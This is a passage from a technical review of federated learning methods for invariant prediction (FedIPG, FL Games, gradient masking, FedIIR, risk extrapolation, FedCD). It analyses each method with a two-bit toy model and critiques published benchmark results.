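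Hao and colleagues derive the penalty differently. They split each client's optimum into a shared invariant part and a local part at right angles to it. They then treat the negative gradient at the invariant part as pointing towards the client's optimum, so it should also be at right angles to the invariant part. The gradient only approximates that direction. At the digit predictor (0.5, 0) in the two-bit model, the first client's negative gradient is (0, 0.6), which is at right angles to the predictor, but the direction to that client's optimum is (−0.29, 0.71), which is not.

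Hao and colleagues state in their Theorem 4 that, for small enough $\lambda$, each client's penalised loss remains convex and has the same optimum as the ordinary loss. They use this to show that training converges. The theorem also confirms that the penalty would have no effect if clients trained to convergence, so the single step per round is essential.

Another difficulty is that $\lambda$ must be small. In the two-bit model, the first client's penalised loss stops being convex when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.5, far below the weight at which the digit predictor overtakes ERM. In the FedIPG experiments with 50 clients, values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.01 worked best. Even multiplied by $L^2$, such a weight would barely change the solution of the two-bit model. The useful range depends on the scale of the loss and the network, but some of FedIPG's gains may come from general regularisation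 rather than invariance.

FedIPG also includes an exit strategy, in which clients that are very slow or have unusual data withdraw before training begins and later use the finished model. Hao and colleagues found that one client with strongly rotated digits could lower accuracy by up to 20% in a group of 20. This strategy has a drawback for IRM, because the clients with the most unusual data may be the ones whose data show which features are spurious.

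### How well FedIPG worked

The first tests used rotated digits and two image datasets, PACS and VLCS, and held out one environment at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the held-out environment, including results for the invariant-feature method FedIIR.

| Task and number of clients | FedAvg | FedIIR | FedIPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, 5 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 96.4 |
| Rotated MNIST, 50 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
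| PACS, 5 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| PACS, 50 | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.3 |
| VLCS, 5 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| VLCS, 50 | 70.1 | 74.5 | 75.3 |

FedIPG's advantage over FedAvg was at most about two points with five clients, but three to five points with 50, where each client had less data. FedIPG needed half as many communication rounds as FedIIR. None of these tasks has a planted spurious feature that reverses at test time, so they measure how well a method handles a new style or angle more than how well it removes a misleading cue.

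Hao and colleagues added a spurious correlation in their second set of tests by colouring the digits, the background or both with ten colours that were strongly linked to the label in training but not in testing. The methods they compared included ERM trained on all the data in one place.

| Coloured area | ERM, central | FedAvg | FedIPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 55.8 ± 2.6 | 45.7 ± 1.5 | 64.0 ± 1.5 |
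| Background | 52.8 ± 1.3 | 49.7 ± 1.2 | 62.8 ± 1.2 |
| Both | 66.5 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 4.2 | 62.1 ± 4.2 |

FedIPG had the best accuracy in the first two settings. In the third it was well ahead of FedAvg but 4.4 points behind central ERM. That gap is about one standard deviation, so it may be partly chance. Hao and colleagues concede that FedIPG is still relatively weak at identifying causal features and does not match centralised training.

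The researchers set a target of 60% and increased the data until FedIPG reached it, so the similar scores in the three settings do not show that FedIPG is insensitive to the strength of the misleading colour. The first setting used five clients with 600 images each, and the third used 20 clients with 2,000 each, more than 13 times as much data.

The comparison with central ERM also leaves unclear how much accuracy federation loses, because the two methods have different objectives. With one step per round, FedIPG should give the same result as central training on the same objective, provided both use the same client weights. Comparing FedIPG with a central version would show whether the federated rounds reduce accuracy or the penalty itself limits it.

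## Other ways to find what clients have in common

IRMv1 tests whether rescaling the model's output would lower any client's loss. Other methods compare the clients' classifiers, updates or losses. Each relies on its own assumption about what should match across clients when a model uses only invariant features, and some of these assumptions fail on tasks that IRM can solve.

### A game between environments

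Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, give each of the $m$ environments its own classifier $w^e$. The model predicts with the average of them all, on top of a shared representation $\Phi$:

$$w^{av} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_e w^e$$

Each environment changes only its own classifier, to minimise the risk of the averaged classifier on that environment's data. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where no environment can reduce its risk by changing its own classifier while the others stay fixed.

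Equilibria and invariant predictors coincide if sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted, as with linear classifiers. Suppose the classifiers are at an equilibrium, but another classifier $w'$ has lower risk than their average in environment $e$. That environment could then set its own classifier to $m w' - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q$, which would make the average $w'$ and lower its risk. This contradicts the equilibrium, so the average must be optimal in every environment. Conversely, if the average is optimal in every environment, no environment can lower its risk by changing its own classifier.

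This result also covers many nonlinear classifiers, for which Arjovsky could not find a suitable penalty. The game has no penalty weight to tune, but an equilibrium has to exist and training has to reach it.

Ahuja and colleagues use two versions of the game, one that learns the representation and one that fixes it so that the classifiers work directly on the input. They prove that fixing the representation loses nothing compared with using a reversible one, but reversible representations cannot discard colour. In Coloured MNIST, no unrestricted classifier of the whole image is optimal in both training environments, so the theorem does not explain why the fixed version might work there. The version that learns the representation updates it by ordinary gradient steps on the total risk, which do not discourage the use of colour.

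### Why the training oscillates

The environments take turns to move, which is called best response dynamics. This can go wrong in the two-bit model. Suppose each client has a linear classifier with one weight for the digit and one for colour, all starting at zero. On its turn, each client sets its weights so that the average of the clients' classifiers is optimal for its own data.

| Turn | Client that moves | Colour weight, client 1 | Colour weight, client 2 | Colour weight, average |
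|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.43 | −0.44 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.87 | −0.44 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.87 | −0.88 | 0.49 |

The average weight for colour alternates between the value that is best for one client and the value that is best for the other, while the clients' own weights move apart without limit. No equilibrium exists, because no single average is best for both clients.

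Limits on the weights create an equilibrium but do not make it invariant. Ahuja and colleagues prove that linear classifiers with limited weights have an equilibrium, and that their average is invariant if no weight is at its limit. In the two-bit model, however, client 1's colour weight and client 2's digit weight both end at their limits. The average then has a weight of 0.30 on the digit and 0.51 on colour, so it still predicts the label that matches the colour.

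Ahuja and colleagues saw a similar oscillation in neural networks trained on coloured pictures of clothing. The training accuracy rose, then began to alternate between about 88% and 75%. In the more accurate state the model relied heavily on colour, so most of its remaining errors were on images with a misleading colour. When the model was next trained on the environment with the weaker colour link, these errors reduced its reliance on colour, and training on the other environment then restored it.

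In the less accurate state, the networks' predictions were almost uncorrelated with colour, unlike those of the linear model above, so Ahuja and colleagues stop training in that state. They wait for a set number of steps, then stop when the training accuracy falls below a threshold, which they choose by looking at the accuracy plot. The game has no penalty weight, but its result depends on this threshold.

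The table gives test accuracy in per cent on four two-label tasks. The last column is for ERM on data without the misleading cue.

| Task | IRM | Game, fixed representation | Game, learned representation | ERM without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 71.4 |
| Coloured clothing | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 74.7 |
| Coloured shapes | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 67.0 |
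| Clothing with patches of noise | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 74.7 |

The game was clearly more accurate than IRM only on coloured clothing, but its results varied less between runs on every task. On coloured shapes, all three methods did no better than guessing.

### FL Games

FL Games, by Gupta and colleagues, adapts the game to federated learning by making each client a player. The server updates the representation with FedSGD, and each client updates its own classifier. FL Games makes three changes to the original game.

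First, all clients move at the same time. If they take turns, the last client has to wait for all the others, and the number of rounds needed to reach equilibrium rises sharply with the number of clients. In tests with 2 to 10 clients, simultaneous moves avoided this rise and gave similar or better accuracy.

Second, each client stores past versions of the other clients' classifiers in a buffer and responds to those as well as to the current ones. Client $k$ minimises

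$$R^k\left(\frac{1}{m}\left[w_k + \sum_{q \neq k} w^q + \sum_{p \neq k} \frac{1}{|B_p|} \sum_j w^p_j\right] \circ \Phi\right)$$

where $B_p$ is the buffer of client $p$'s past classifiers $w^p_j$. Averaging over the past smooths out sudden changes. With a buffer of five models, the accuracy on Coloured MNIST oscillated about once every 50 rounds instead of at every step.

Third, clients compute the gradient for the representation on all their data instead of a mini-batch. Gupta and colleagues report that this change and the buffer together roughly halved the number of rounds.

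Simultaneous moves have a theoretical drawback. If the classifiers are linear and each client takes a plain gradient step, client $k$ changes its classifier by $-\frac{\eta}{m}\nabla R^k(w^{av})$. The average therefore changes by

$$-\frac{\eta}{m^2}\sum_k \nabla R^k(w^{av})$$

This is a gradient step on the total risk, so the game reduces to ERM. The experiments used nonlinear networks and the Adam optimiser, so the reduction does not apply exactly to them. But any advantage over ERM has to come from the nonlinearity, Adam, the buffer or the stopping rule.

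FL Games also requires more communication than FedAvg. Each client needs every other client's classifier, so its download grows with the number of clients. This is manageable for ten hospitals but not for a million phones. Gupta and colleagues argue that the buffer adds no communication, because a client can keep a running sum of past models. A running sum does not work for nonlinear networks, because summing the models' parameters does not give the sum of their predictions, so the client has to store and run the past models separately. The clients also see one another's classifiers, whereas in FedAvg they see only the average.

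### How well the games worked

Gupta and colleagues tested FL Games on Coloured MNIST and on Spurious CIFAR10, a task they built from small photographs of vehicles and animals. In Spurious CIFAR10, the misleading cue is a black patch in the top left or top right corner, and it misleads at the same rates as colour does in Coloured MNIST. An ideal invariant model would reach 75% on both tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

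| Method | Coloured MNIST, training | Coloured MNIST, test | Spurious CIFAR10, training | Spurious CIFAR10, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5 | 12.5 ± 4.3 | 85.4 | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| Turns, fixed representation | 55.8 | 66.6 ± 1.6 | 50.4 | 47.4 ± 4.3 |
| Turns, learned representation | 56.4 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 61.7 | 46.1 ± 6.0 |
| Turns, fixed, buffer | 62.8 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 64.0 | 45.5 ± 1.0 |
| Turns, learned, buffer and full gradients | 61.0 | 65.8 ± 3.3 | 50.4 | 50.9 ± 3.3 |
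| Simultaneous, fixed | 58.0 | 67.1 ± 3.0 | 55.1 | 52.1 ± 1.6 |
| Simultaneous, learned | 52.9 | 68.3 ± 5.2 | 50.4 | 50.4 ± 3.0 |
| Simultaneous, fixed, buffer | 61.1 | 67.2 ± 3.0 | 57.0 | 49.6 ± 1.4 |
| Simultaneous, learned, buffer and full gradients | 63.1 | 65.7 ± 1.5 | 45.8 | 49.9 ± 5.7 |

These figures come from the May 2022 version of the paper. The November version changes two test results on Spurious CIFAR10, from 47.4% to 45.4% and from 49.6% to 54.7%.

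On Spurious CIFAR10, models trained with the games no longer relied on the patch, but they were about as accurate as guessing. The results on Coloured MNIST were better, but every version of the game produced higher accuracy at test than in training, whereas a model that ignored colour would have the same accuracy in both. The models had probably learned to associate colours slightly with the opposite labels from those usual in training, which helps only because the test environment reverses the usual pairing. At a new client with the usual colours, their accuracy would probably be closer to the 53% to 63% they had in training. The stopping rule favours such models because it ends training when the training accuracy is low.

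The evidence from tasks with more classes is stronger. With ten classes, each with its own colour, both turn-taking and simultaneous games with a fixed representation reached a test accuracy of about 69% to 71%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training accuracy was 80% to 82%, so the models probably still relied partly on colour.

The November version adds two standard federated methods. FedProx keeps each client's model close to the shared one, and FedBN lets each client keep its own normalisation layers. Their test accuracies on Coloured MNIST were 29.3% and 47.2%, but their training accuracies above 99% show that they had memorised much of their training data.

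The FedSGD baseline for coloured clothing calls for caution because its training and test results, 83.49% and 20.13%, are identical to those Ahuja and colleagues gave for ERM on a different task, clothing with patches of noise. The FedAvg result of 13.3% is a safer comparison for the games' 68% to 72%.

Gupta and colleagues also let clients take more local steps before sharing their classifiers. Test accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. When each client used all its data for an update, training converged without the usual oscillations, but to a less accurate model.

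### Masking updates that disagree

Gradient masking checks whether the clients' updates agree in direction. It assumes that invariant features push a parameter the same way at every client, while spurious features push it in different directions. The masks come from Tenison and colleagues' *Gradient Masked Federated Optimization* (2021), while Francis and colleagues built CausalFed on IRM. The FL Games paper swaps these attributions.

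In that first version, clients return both their trained models and a gradient with respect to the model they started from. The server averages the models and adds a step along the masked gradient. Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, simplified the method so that clients send only their usual FedAvg update. If $\Delta^n_j$ is client $n$'s update to parameter $j$, and $N$ clients take part, the server computes an agreement score:

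$$A_j = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \operatorname{sign}(\Delta^n_j)\right|$$

If the score $A_j$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, the server applies the average update in full. Otherwise it multiplies the update by $A_j$. Tenison and colleagues use $\tau = 0.4$, so a parameter gets its full update if at least seven clients in ten agree on the direction. If six agree and four disagree, the score is 0.2 and the parameter gets a fifth of its update. An earlier all-or-nothing mask reached similar accuracy but needed more rounds, because it blocked updates to too many parameters.

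The assumption fails in the two-bit model because colour predicts the label at both training clients, so both raise its weight from zero. Their updates have opposite signs only once the weight lies between the two clients' optimal values. With small steps, masking stops at weights of about 0.30 for the digit and 0.51 for colour. These weights match the equilibrium of the game with bounded weights to two decimal places, and they give the wrong answer 90% of the time when the colours reverse. Masking could stop a model from relying on the traces of a portable X-ray machine if they predicted illness at half the hospitals and health at the other half, but not if they predicted illness everywhere to different degrees.

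Tenison and colleagues tested masking on a ten-digit version of Coloured MNIST, in which each client had its own links between colours and digits and the test data had new ones. Each client also held only two of the ten digits. Masking raised FedAvg's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.2% with 10 clients and from 84.5% to 86.2% with 500. Plain FedAvg already did well, so the colours were much less misleading than those in the original Coloured MNIST.

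On handwriting from people who took no part in training, the effect of masking depended on how many of the 3,000 clients the server sampled per round. Masking raised FedAvg's accuracy from 94.3% to 95.6% when the server sampled 30 clients, but lowered it from 96.2% to 95.6% when the server sampled 10.

Tenison and colleagues also tested single rounds of training on clothing images, averaging the results over three trials. With five of ten clients taking part, masking raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.1% for the participants and from 75.1% to 78.5% for the others. With only two participants, it raised the other clients' accuracy from 71.6% to 75.8% but lowered the participants' from 89.6% to 86.7%. Two clients either agree completely or not at all, so the server discards every update on which they differ.

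Tenison and colleagues prove convergence by treating the masks as random and independent of the gradients, although real masks depend on the gradients. They describe the proof as a sanity check that does not explain the method's accuracy.

### Aligning gradients with FedIIR

FedIIR compares the whole gradient instead of its signs. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships*, begin with the disagreement between clients' best classifiers:

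$$I(\Phi, C) = \sup_z \sup_{c, c'} |w_c^*(z) - w_{c'}^*(z)|$$

Here $w_c^*$ is the best classifier for client $c$, and $z$ is a feature value. If this quantity is zero across all possible clients, one classifier is optimal for all of them, and the predictor is invariant.

Finding every client's best classifier would take too long, so Guo and colleagues consider a single gradient step from the shared classifier. To a first approximation, the resulting difference between two clients' predictions is at most a constant times the difference between their gradients. They therefore add a penalty on that difference to each client's loss:

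$$R_c(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|\nabla_\omega R_c(\theta) - \nabla_\omega R(\theta)\right\|^2$$

In this objective, $\theta$ contains all the model's parameters, $\omega$ contains only the classifier's parameters, $R$ is the average risk over clients, and $\gamma$ is the penalty weight.

If the classifier is a multiplier on the output, its gradient for client $c$ is the derivative $s_c$ from IRMv1. IRMv1 penalises $s_c^2$, and FedIIR penalises $(s_c - \bar{s})^2$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average over clients. The two penalties are equal when $\bar{s}$ is zero, as it is for the colour-only predictor $0.7X_2$ in the two-bit model. FedIIR therefore requires only that the gradient be the same for every client, whereas IRM requires that no client can improve the classifier.

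A round has four steps:

1. The server sends the model to a sample of clients.
2. Each client returns the gradient of its risk with respect to the classifier, computed on all its data.
3. The server sends the average of these gradients back.
4. Each client trains for several steps on the penalised loss, with the average gradient held fixed, and returns its model update.

FedIIR therefore needs an extra exchange in every round. The messages are small, since the classifier is usually only the last layer or two, but on slow connections the extra wait may matter more than the size of the messages. When the server samples few clients, the average gradient is noisy, so Guo and colleagues smooth it with a moving average over rounds.

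Holding the average gradient fixed is harmless if clients take one step, because their deviations from it sum to zero. If they take many steps, FedIIR has the same weakness as IRMv1, because the average gradient is close to zero near the ERM solution and a client can match it by training to its own optimum, where its own gradient is zero. In the experiments, clients went through their data once per round.

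Guo and colleagues prove that FedIIR converges with several local steps, but their result concerns the ordinary average risk and assumes a fixed representation. It shows that training with the penalty can still find a model with a low average loss, as ERM does.

A separate theorem describes the new clients to which the model should generalise. It covers clients whose data distribution is a weighted combination of the training clients' distributions, with weights that add up to 1 but may be as low as $-\nu$. For a loss of at most $M$, the risk at any such client is at most

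$$R(f) + (1 + m\nu)M\left[I(\Phi, C) + \rho\right]$$

where $m$ is the number of training clients and $\rho$ is the largest distance between their input distributions.

The test environment in the two-bit model is such a combination. Colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time in training, and weights of $-7$ and 8 give the test rate of 90%, so $\nu = 7$ and the multiplier is 15. For the digit predictor, the disagreement is zero, but the input distributions differ by 0.05 because digit and colour conflict in 30% of cases at one client and 35% at the other. The bound on the error rate is therefore $0.25 + 15 \times 0.05 = 1$, which every predictor satisfies. The theorem is informative only for clients within or near the training range.

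Guo and colleagues tested FedIIR on rotated digits and three sets of photographs or artwork, holding out one environment at a time. The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out environment.

| Task | FedAvg, few clients | FedIIR, few clients | FedAvg, 50 clients | FedIIR, 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 94.5 | 95.0 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| VLCS | 76.3 | 76.6 | 65.0 | 74.1 |
| PACS | 83.1 | 83.7 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
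| OfficeHome | 68.5 | 69.2 | 60.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 77.0 |

FedIIR gained only half a point on average with few clients, but almost six points with 50 clients, of which three to five took part in each round. Some of this gain may reflect faster training, since every method stopped after 100 rounds and FedIIR improved more quickly, particularly in the first 50.

Hao and colleagues later found smaller gains for FedIIR in their tests of FedIPG, which also used 50 clients. FedIIR's lead over FedAvg was 2.5 points on PACS instead of 6.6, and 4.4 on VLCS instead of 9.1. FedIIR is also sensitive to $\gamma$. It beat FedAvg with values from 0.0001 to 0.01, but did worse with 0.1. None of the four tasks has a planted cue that reverses at test, so the results do not show whether FedIIR would solve Coloured MNIST.

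### Equalising the clients' losses

Risk extrapolation assumes that a model with only invariant features has the same loss everywhere. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose two objectives. The minimax version is

$$\max_{\lambda} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1, \quad \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{min}$$

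If $\lambda_{min}$ is zero, this is ordinary worst-case training. Negative values extend it beyond the training environments. The max-min version of IRMv1 does the same with penalties instead of risks. For a model that relies on colour in Coloured MNIST, a minimum of $-1$ simulates an environment where colour is wrong 30% of the time.

The simpler version, which *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) describes as easier to optimise, adds the variance of the risks to their sum:

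$$\sum_e R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

In the two-bit model, the digit predictor has a risk of 0.375 in both training environments, so the variance is zero. The colour-only predictor has risks of 0.185 and 0.325, with a variance of 0.0049. For a general linear predictor with weights $w_1$ on the digit and $w_2$ on colour, the two risks differ by

$$w_2(1 - aw_1)(b_1 - b_2)$$

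where $a$ is the average of $X_1Y$, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the averages of $X_2Y$ in the two environments. The difference is zero only if the model ignores colour or if $w_1 = 1/a$, a weight so large that the ordinary loss rules it out.

Risk extrapolation therefore also rejects the colour-reliant predictor of Kamath and colleagues, whose gradient-norm penalty is zero but whose losses are 0.15 and 0.17. Like IRMv1, risk extrapolation removes colour completely only in the limit of an infinite penalty. For large $\beta$ in the original two-bit model, the remaining weight on colour is about $93/\beta$, compared with $105/\lambda$ for IRMv1.

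Krueger and colleagues show on Coloured MNIST that the method may have to raise the loss in the environment where the model does best. A penalty weight of 100 gave the lowest worst-case training loss, so training that only minimises the worst-case loss would stop there. Larger weights raised the training losses but made performance more consistent between environments, because the network learned to use shape instead of colour.

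Equal losses are a poor sign of invariance when some environments are harder than others. In the example where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the invariant rule has errors of 10 and 20, since $Y$ is noisier in the second environment. The pooled ERM rule has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. Risk extrapolation therefore strongly favours the ERM rule, although IRM correctly selects the invariant one. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A hospital with less reliable labels or more complicated patients would cause the same problem.

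In return, risk extrapolation encourages robustness to covariate shift (a change in the inputs alone), where IRM has no advantage over ERM. Krueger and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed IRM on tasks with both covariate shift and spurious correlations, including modified versions of Coloured MNIST. Equal losses can still be misleading, as in the earlier example of five hospitals that each leave their own mark on their images.

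### Risk extrapolation in a federation

Both Tenison and colleagues and Guo and colleagues state that methods such as IRM and risk extrapolation need data or representations from other clients. This is not true of the variance penalty if clients take one step per round. Its gradient gives

$$\nabla L = \sum_k \left(1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}(R_k - \bar{R})\right)\nabla R_k$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average risk. Each client sends its gradient and one additional number, its loss. The server then gives more weight to clients with above-average losses and less, or even negative, weight to the others. For the colour-only predictor with $\beta = 100$, the weights are $-6$ for the client where colour works better and 8 for the other. Unlike IRMv1, this requires no second derivatives.

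The calculation no longer holds if clients train for many steps. A client that knew the average loss could match it on its own data whether or not its model used colour.

*Reducing Spurious Correlation for Federated Domain Generalization* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedCD, a system that applies risk extrapolation when the server combines the clients' trained models. FedAvg gives each model a fixed weight based on its client's number of examples. In FedCD, the server instead finds the weights by solving a risk-extrapolation problem, which requires no additional network.

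Choosing weights for finished models is less powerful than changing how the clients train. In the two-bit model, the clients' own optima have colour weights of 0.71 and 0.49, so every average with positive weights still uses colour. Averaging with weights of $-2.25$ for the first client and 3.25 for the second would cancel the colour weight and leave a weight of 0.66 on the digit. With neural networks, such extreme combinations may not work.

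FedCD therefore also changes the local training. Each client learns a module that weakens some of the features, with parameters $\delta_e$. If $\nabla_e$ is the gradient of the client's loss with respect to these parameters and $p_e$ is the client's share of the data, the modules should minimise

$$\left|\sum_e p_e \|\nabla_e\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_e p_e \nabla_e\Big\|^2\right|$$

This is the variance of the clients' gradients. FedIIR also penalises this variance, but uses the gradients of the classifier. Clients send $\nabla_e$ with their models, and the server returns the average. Ma and colleagues report an average gain of at least 1.45 percentage points over other methods in image classification. For object detection, they report gains of 4.8 and 1.27 points in mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds and labels objects.

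### Selecting features

Some methods decide which features to keep instead of adding an invariance penalty. In FedGen (2022), clients jointly learn masks that separate invariant features from spurious ones. FedCIFL, the method in *Federated Causally Invariant Feature Learning* (2025), reweights each client's examples to reduce spurious correlations before estimating each feature's effect on the label. As with ICP, selecting individual inputs works better for a table of blood tests than for the pixels of an X-ray.

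In the two-bit model, reweighting the data to make digit and colour uncorrelated does not stop colour from helping to predict the label. If the weights depend only on digit and colour, they do not change how often each label occurs for a given combination of the two. When digit and colour conflict in the pooled data, the label still matches the colour 65% of the time. Reweighting can help a model that is too simple for its task, but it cannot by itself remove a useful feature that is an effect of the label.

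FedDDL (2025) separates objects in images from their backgrounds and recombines them so that the background no longer predicts the label. Like FedUni, it depends on altering the right part of the image, and it assumes that the spurious correlation comes from the background.

### What each method sends

The table compares the methods that look for agreement between clients. FedAvg, for reference, sends one model update per client and round.

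| Method | What clients send | What should match between clients | Effect of many local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL Games | Their own classifiers, which all other clients receive, and a gradient for the representation | The best change to the shared average, which should be none | Fewer oscillations but lower test accuracy |
| Gradient-masked averaging | The same update as in FedAvg | The direction of each parameter's update | Works with local steps by design, but in the two-bit model it keeps colour even with single steps |
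| FedIIR | A classifier gradient, then a model update | The gradient of the classifier | The penalty fades as clients approach their own optima |
| Risk extrapolation, variance form | A gradient and the current loss | The loss | Exact only with one step |
| FedCD | A model and a gradient for the feature module | The loss and the module's gradient | Not established |

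## Setting the penalty weight and testing the result

Users of IRMv1 must choose the penalty weight $\lambda$, when during training the penalty takes effect, and which of the trained models to keep. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$, although IRM's performance often depends on it. Selecting by accuracy on new data from the training clients, the obvious method, favours models that use the spurious feature.

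### The range of useful penalty weights

A penalty weight that worked in one study is a poor guide for another. The 2019 sample code uses a weight equivalent to 100,000, while the federated method FedIPG worked best with weights of 0.01 or less. Part of the difference comes from the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles its derivative and so quadruples the penalty, so half the weight then gives the same balance between loss and penalty.

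In the two-bit model, $\lambda$ must exceed about 40 for the digit to outweigh the colour, at which point test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75%. This threshold rises quickly as the clients become more alike, because the penalty on colour depends on the square of the difference between colour's error rates on the two clients. If colour were wrong 14% and 16% of the time instead of 10% and 20%, $\lambda$ would have to be 25 times as large, or about 1,000.

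Sampling noise limits how large the penalty weight $\lambda$ can usefully be. Suppose many clients have $n$ examples each, and each client squares the derivative computed on all its data. Chance differences then give the digit predictor an average penalty of about $0.1875/n$ per client. A rule that always predicts zero avoids this penalty but has a loss 0.125 higher, so its objective is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds about $0.67n$. With 1,000 X-rays per hospital, the useful range of $\lambda$ is about 40 to 670. With 50 examples per client, there is no useful range unless the clients use the two-batch estimate.

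The best $\lambda$ depends on the aim, even on a single task. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained text classifiers on top of DistilBERT, a pretrained language model whose parameters they kept fixed. In one task they put actors' names into film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows the percentage accuracy on test reviews with no added name, a matching name and a misleading name, followed by the drop in percentage points from no name to a misleading name.

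| Method | Test accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 50$ | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 75$ | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A weight of 10 gave the best accuracy but left most of the model's reliance on names in place. At 100, the model overcorrected on positive reviews, doing better on them when the name was misleading. The average of the two losses is lowest at 100 only because they have opposite signs and partly cancel. The average of their absolute values is lowest at 75.

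### When to switch the penalty on

A large penalty can stop a model from learning anything if it applies from the first step. In the two-bit model with $\lambda = 10{,}000$, gradient descent from zero weights ends with a weight of about 0.0001 on the digit and almost none on colour. Always predicting zero incurs no penalty, and the penalty rises in every direction from there. If descent starts from the ERM predictor and takes small enough steps, it shifts weight from colour to digit and ends close to the digit predictor. The code for the 2019 Coloured MNIST experiment therefore keeps the penalty weight at 1 for a set number of steps before raising it.

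Waiting too long is also a mistake, because a network that has memorised its training data has almost no penalty left. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse this for a single example. For an example with label 1 and score $\phi$, the IRMv1 gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$1 + 2\lambda\phi\left[\sigma(\phi) - 1 + \phi\,\sigma(\phi)(1 - \sigma(\phi))\right]$$

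where $\sigma(\phi)$ is the predicted probability of label 1. When $\lambda$ is large, this factor is negative for scores from just above 0 to about 1.28, which correspond to probabilities between 50% and 78%. In that range, training pushes the score back down. Above it, the factor is positive again and training makes the prediction more confident. The penalty therefore makes it harder to start memorising an example but does not undo memorisation that has already happened.

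The formula is only a rough guide because it treats each example as its own environment, whereas the real penalty averages over a whole client. But Qiao and Low's experiment on Coloured MNIST is consistent with it. After 20,000 training steps with 25% label noise, ERM had memorised many of the wrong labels, while IRM and risk extrapolation had memorised far fewer.

The penalty should therefore start after the model has learned some useful features but before it fits the noise in the labels. The best starting step depends on the network and the data, so it should be tuned in the same search as $\lambda$. In federated learning, the starting point is counted in rounds.

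### Why familiar data select the wrong model

Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRM networks on Coloured MNIST with many random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the two training environments and the test environment. They therefore selected the published model partly on the same test data they used to evaluate it. They chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily, which gave IRM a further advantage.

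Kamath and colleagues repeated the original task with squared error and random settings drawn from the same ranges. IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage did not depend entirely on selection. But when they picked the IRMv1 network with the lowest objective on the training environments, using $\lambda = 10^6$, its test loss was clearly higher than that of always predicting zero. They therefore could not use the training data to find the better networks that the search had produced.

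Validation on new examples from the training clients has the same weakness. Grunenwald and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on nine combinations of text dataset and planted shortcut. ERM was more accurate in all nine on validation data from the training distribution, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. But IRM was more accurate in every case when the shortcut reversed, so choosing by validation accuracy would always have selected the method that was less accurate after the reversal.

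The two-bit model illustrates what testing on a held-out client can add. The table compares a model that predicts from the colour with one that predicts from the digit.

| Data used for selection | Colour wrong | Colour model | Digit model | Model selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation data | 15% | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Held-out client, similar to the others | 15% | 85% | 75% | Colour |
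| Held-out client, weaker shortcut | 30% | 70% | 75% | Digit |
| Test environment | 90% | 10% | 75% | Digit |

A held-out client helps only if colour predicts the wrong label there more than 25% of the time. The best choice is a client where the suspected shortcut probably works poorly, such as a hospital that uses portable machines for routine scans. However, holding out this client removes its data from training, where an unusual client would also be valuable.

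Selection on test data always favours the right model in this example, but it measures how good a method could be if someone already had labelled examples from the new environment. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ for their nine main comparisons this way, after trying 50, 75, 100 and 125 and keeping the value that most often had the best or nearly the best accuracy on the reversed data. The differences between the four values were mostly small, so the choice probably explains little of IRM's lead, but they did not test a method of choosing $\lambda$ that a user could follow. Qiao and Low also selected models using labelled data from the test distribution, and on some tasks they used 20% of the test data for this.

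### What a single test environment hides

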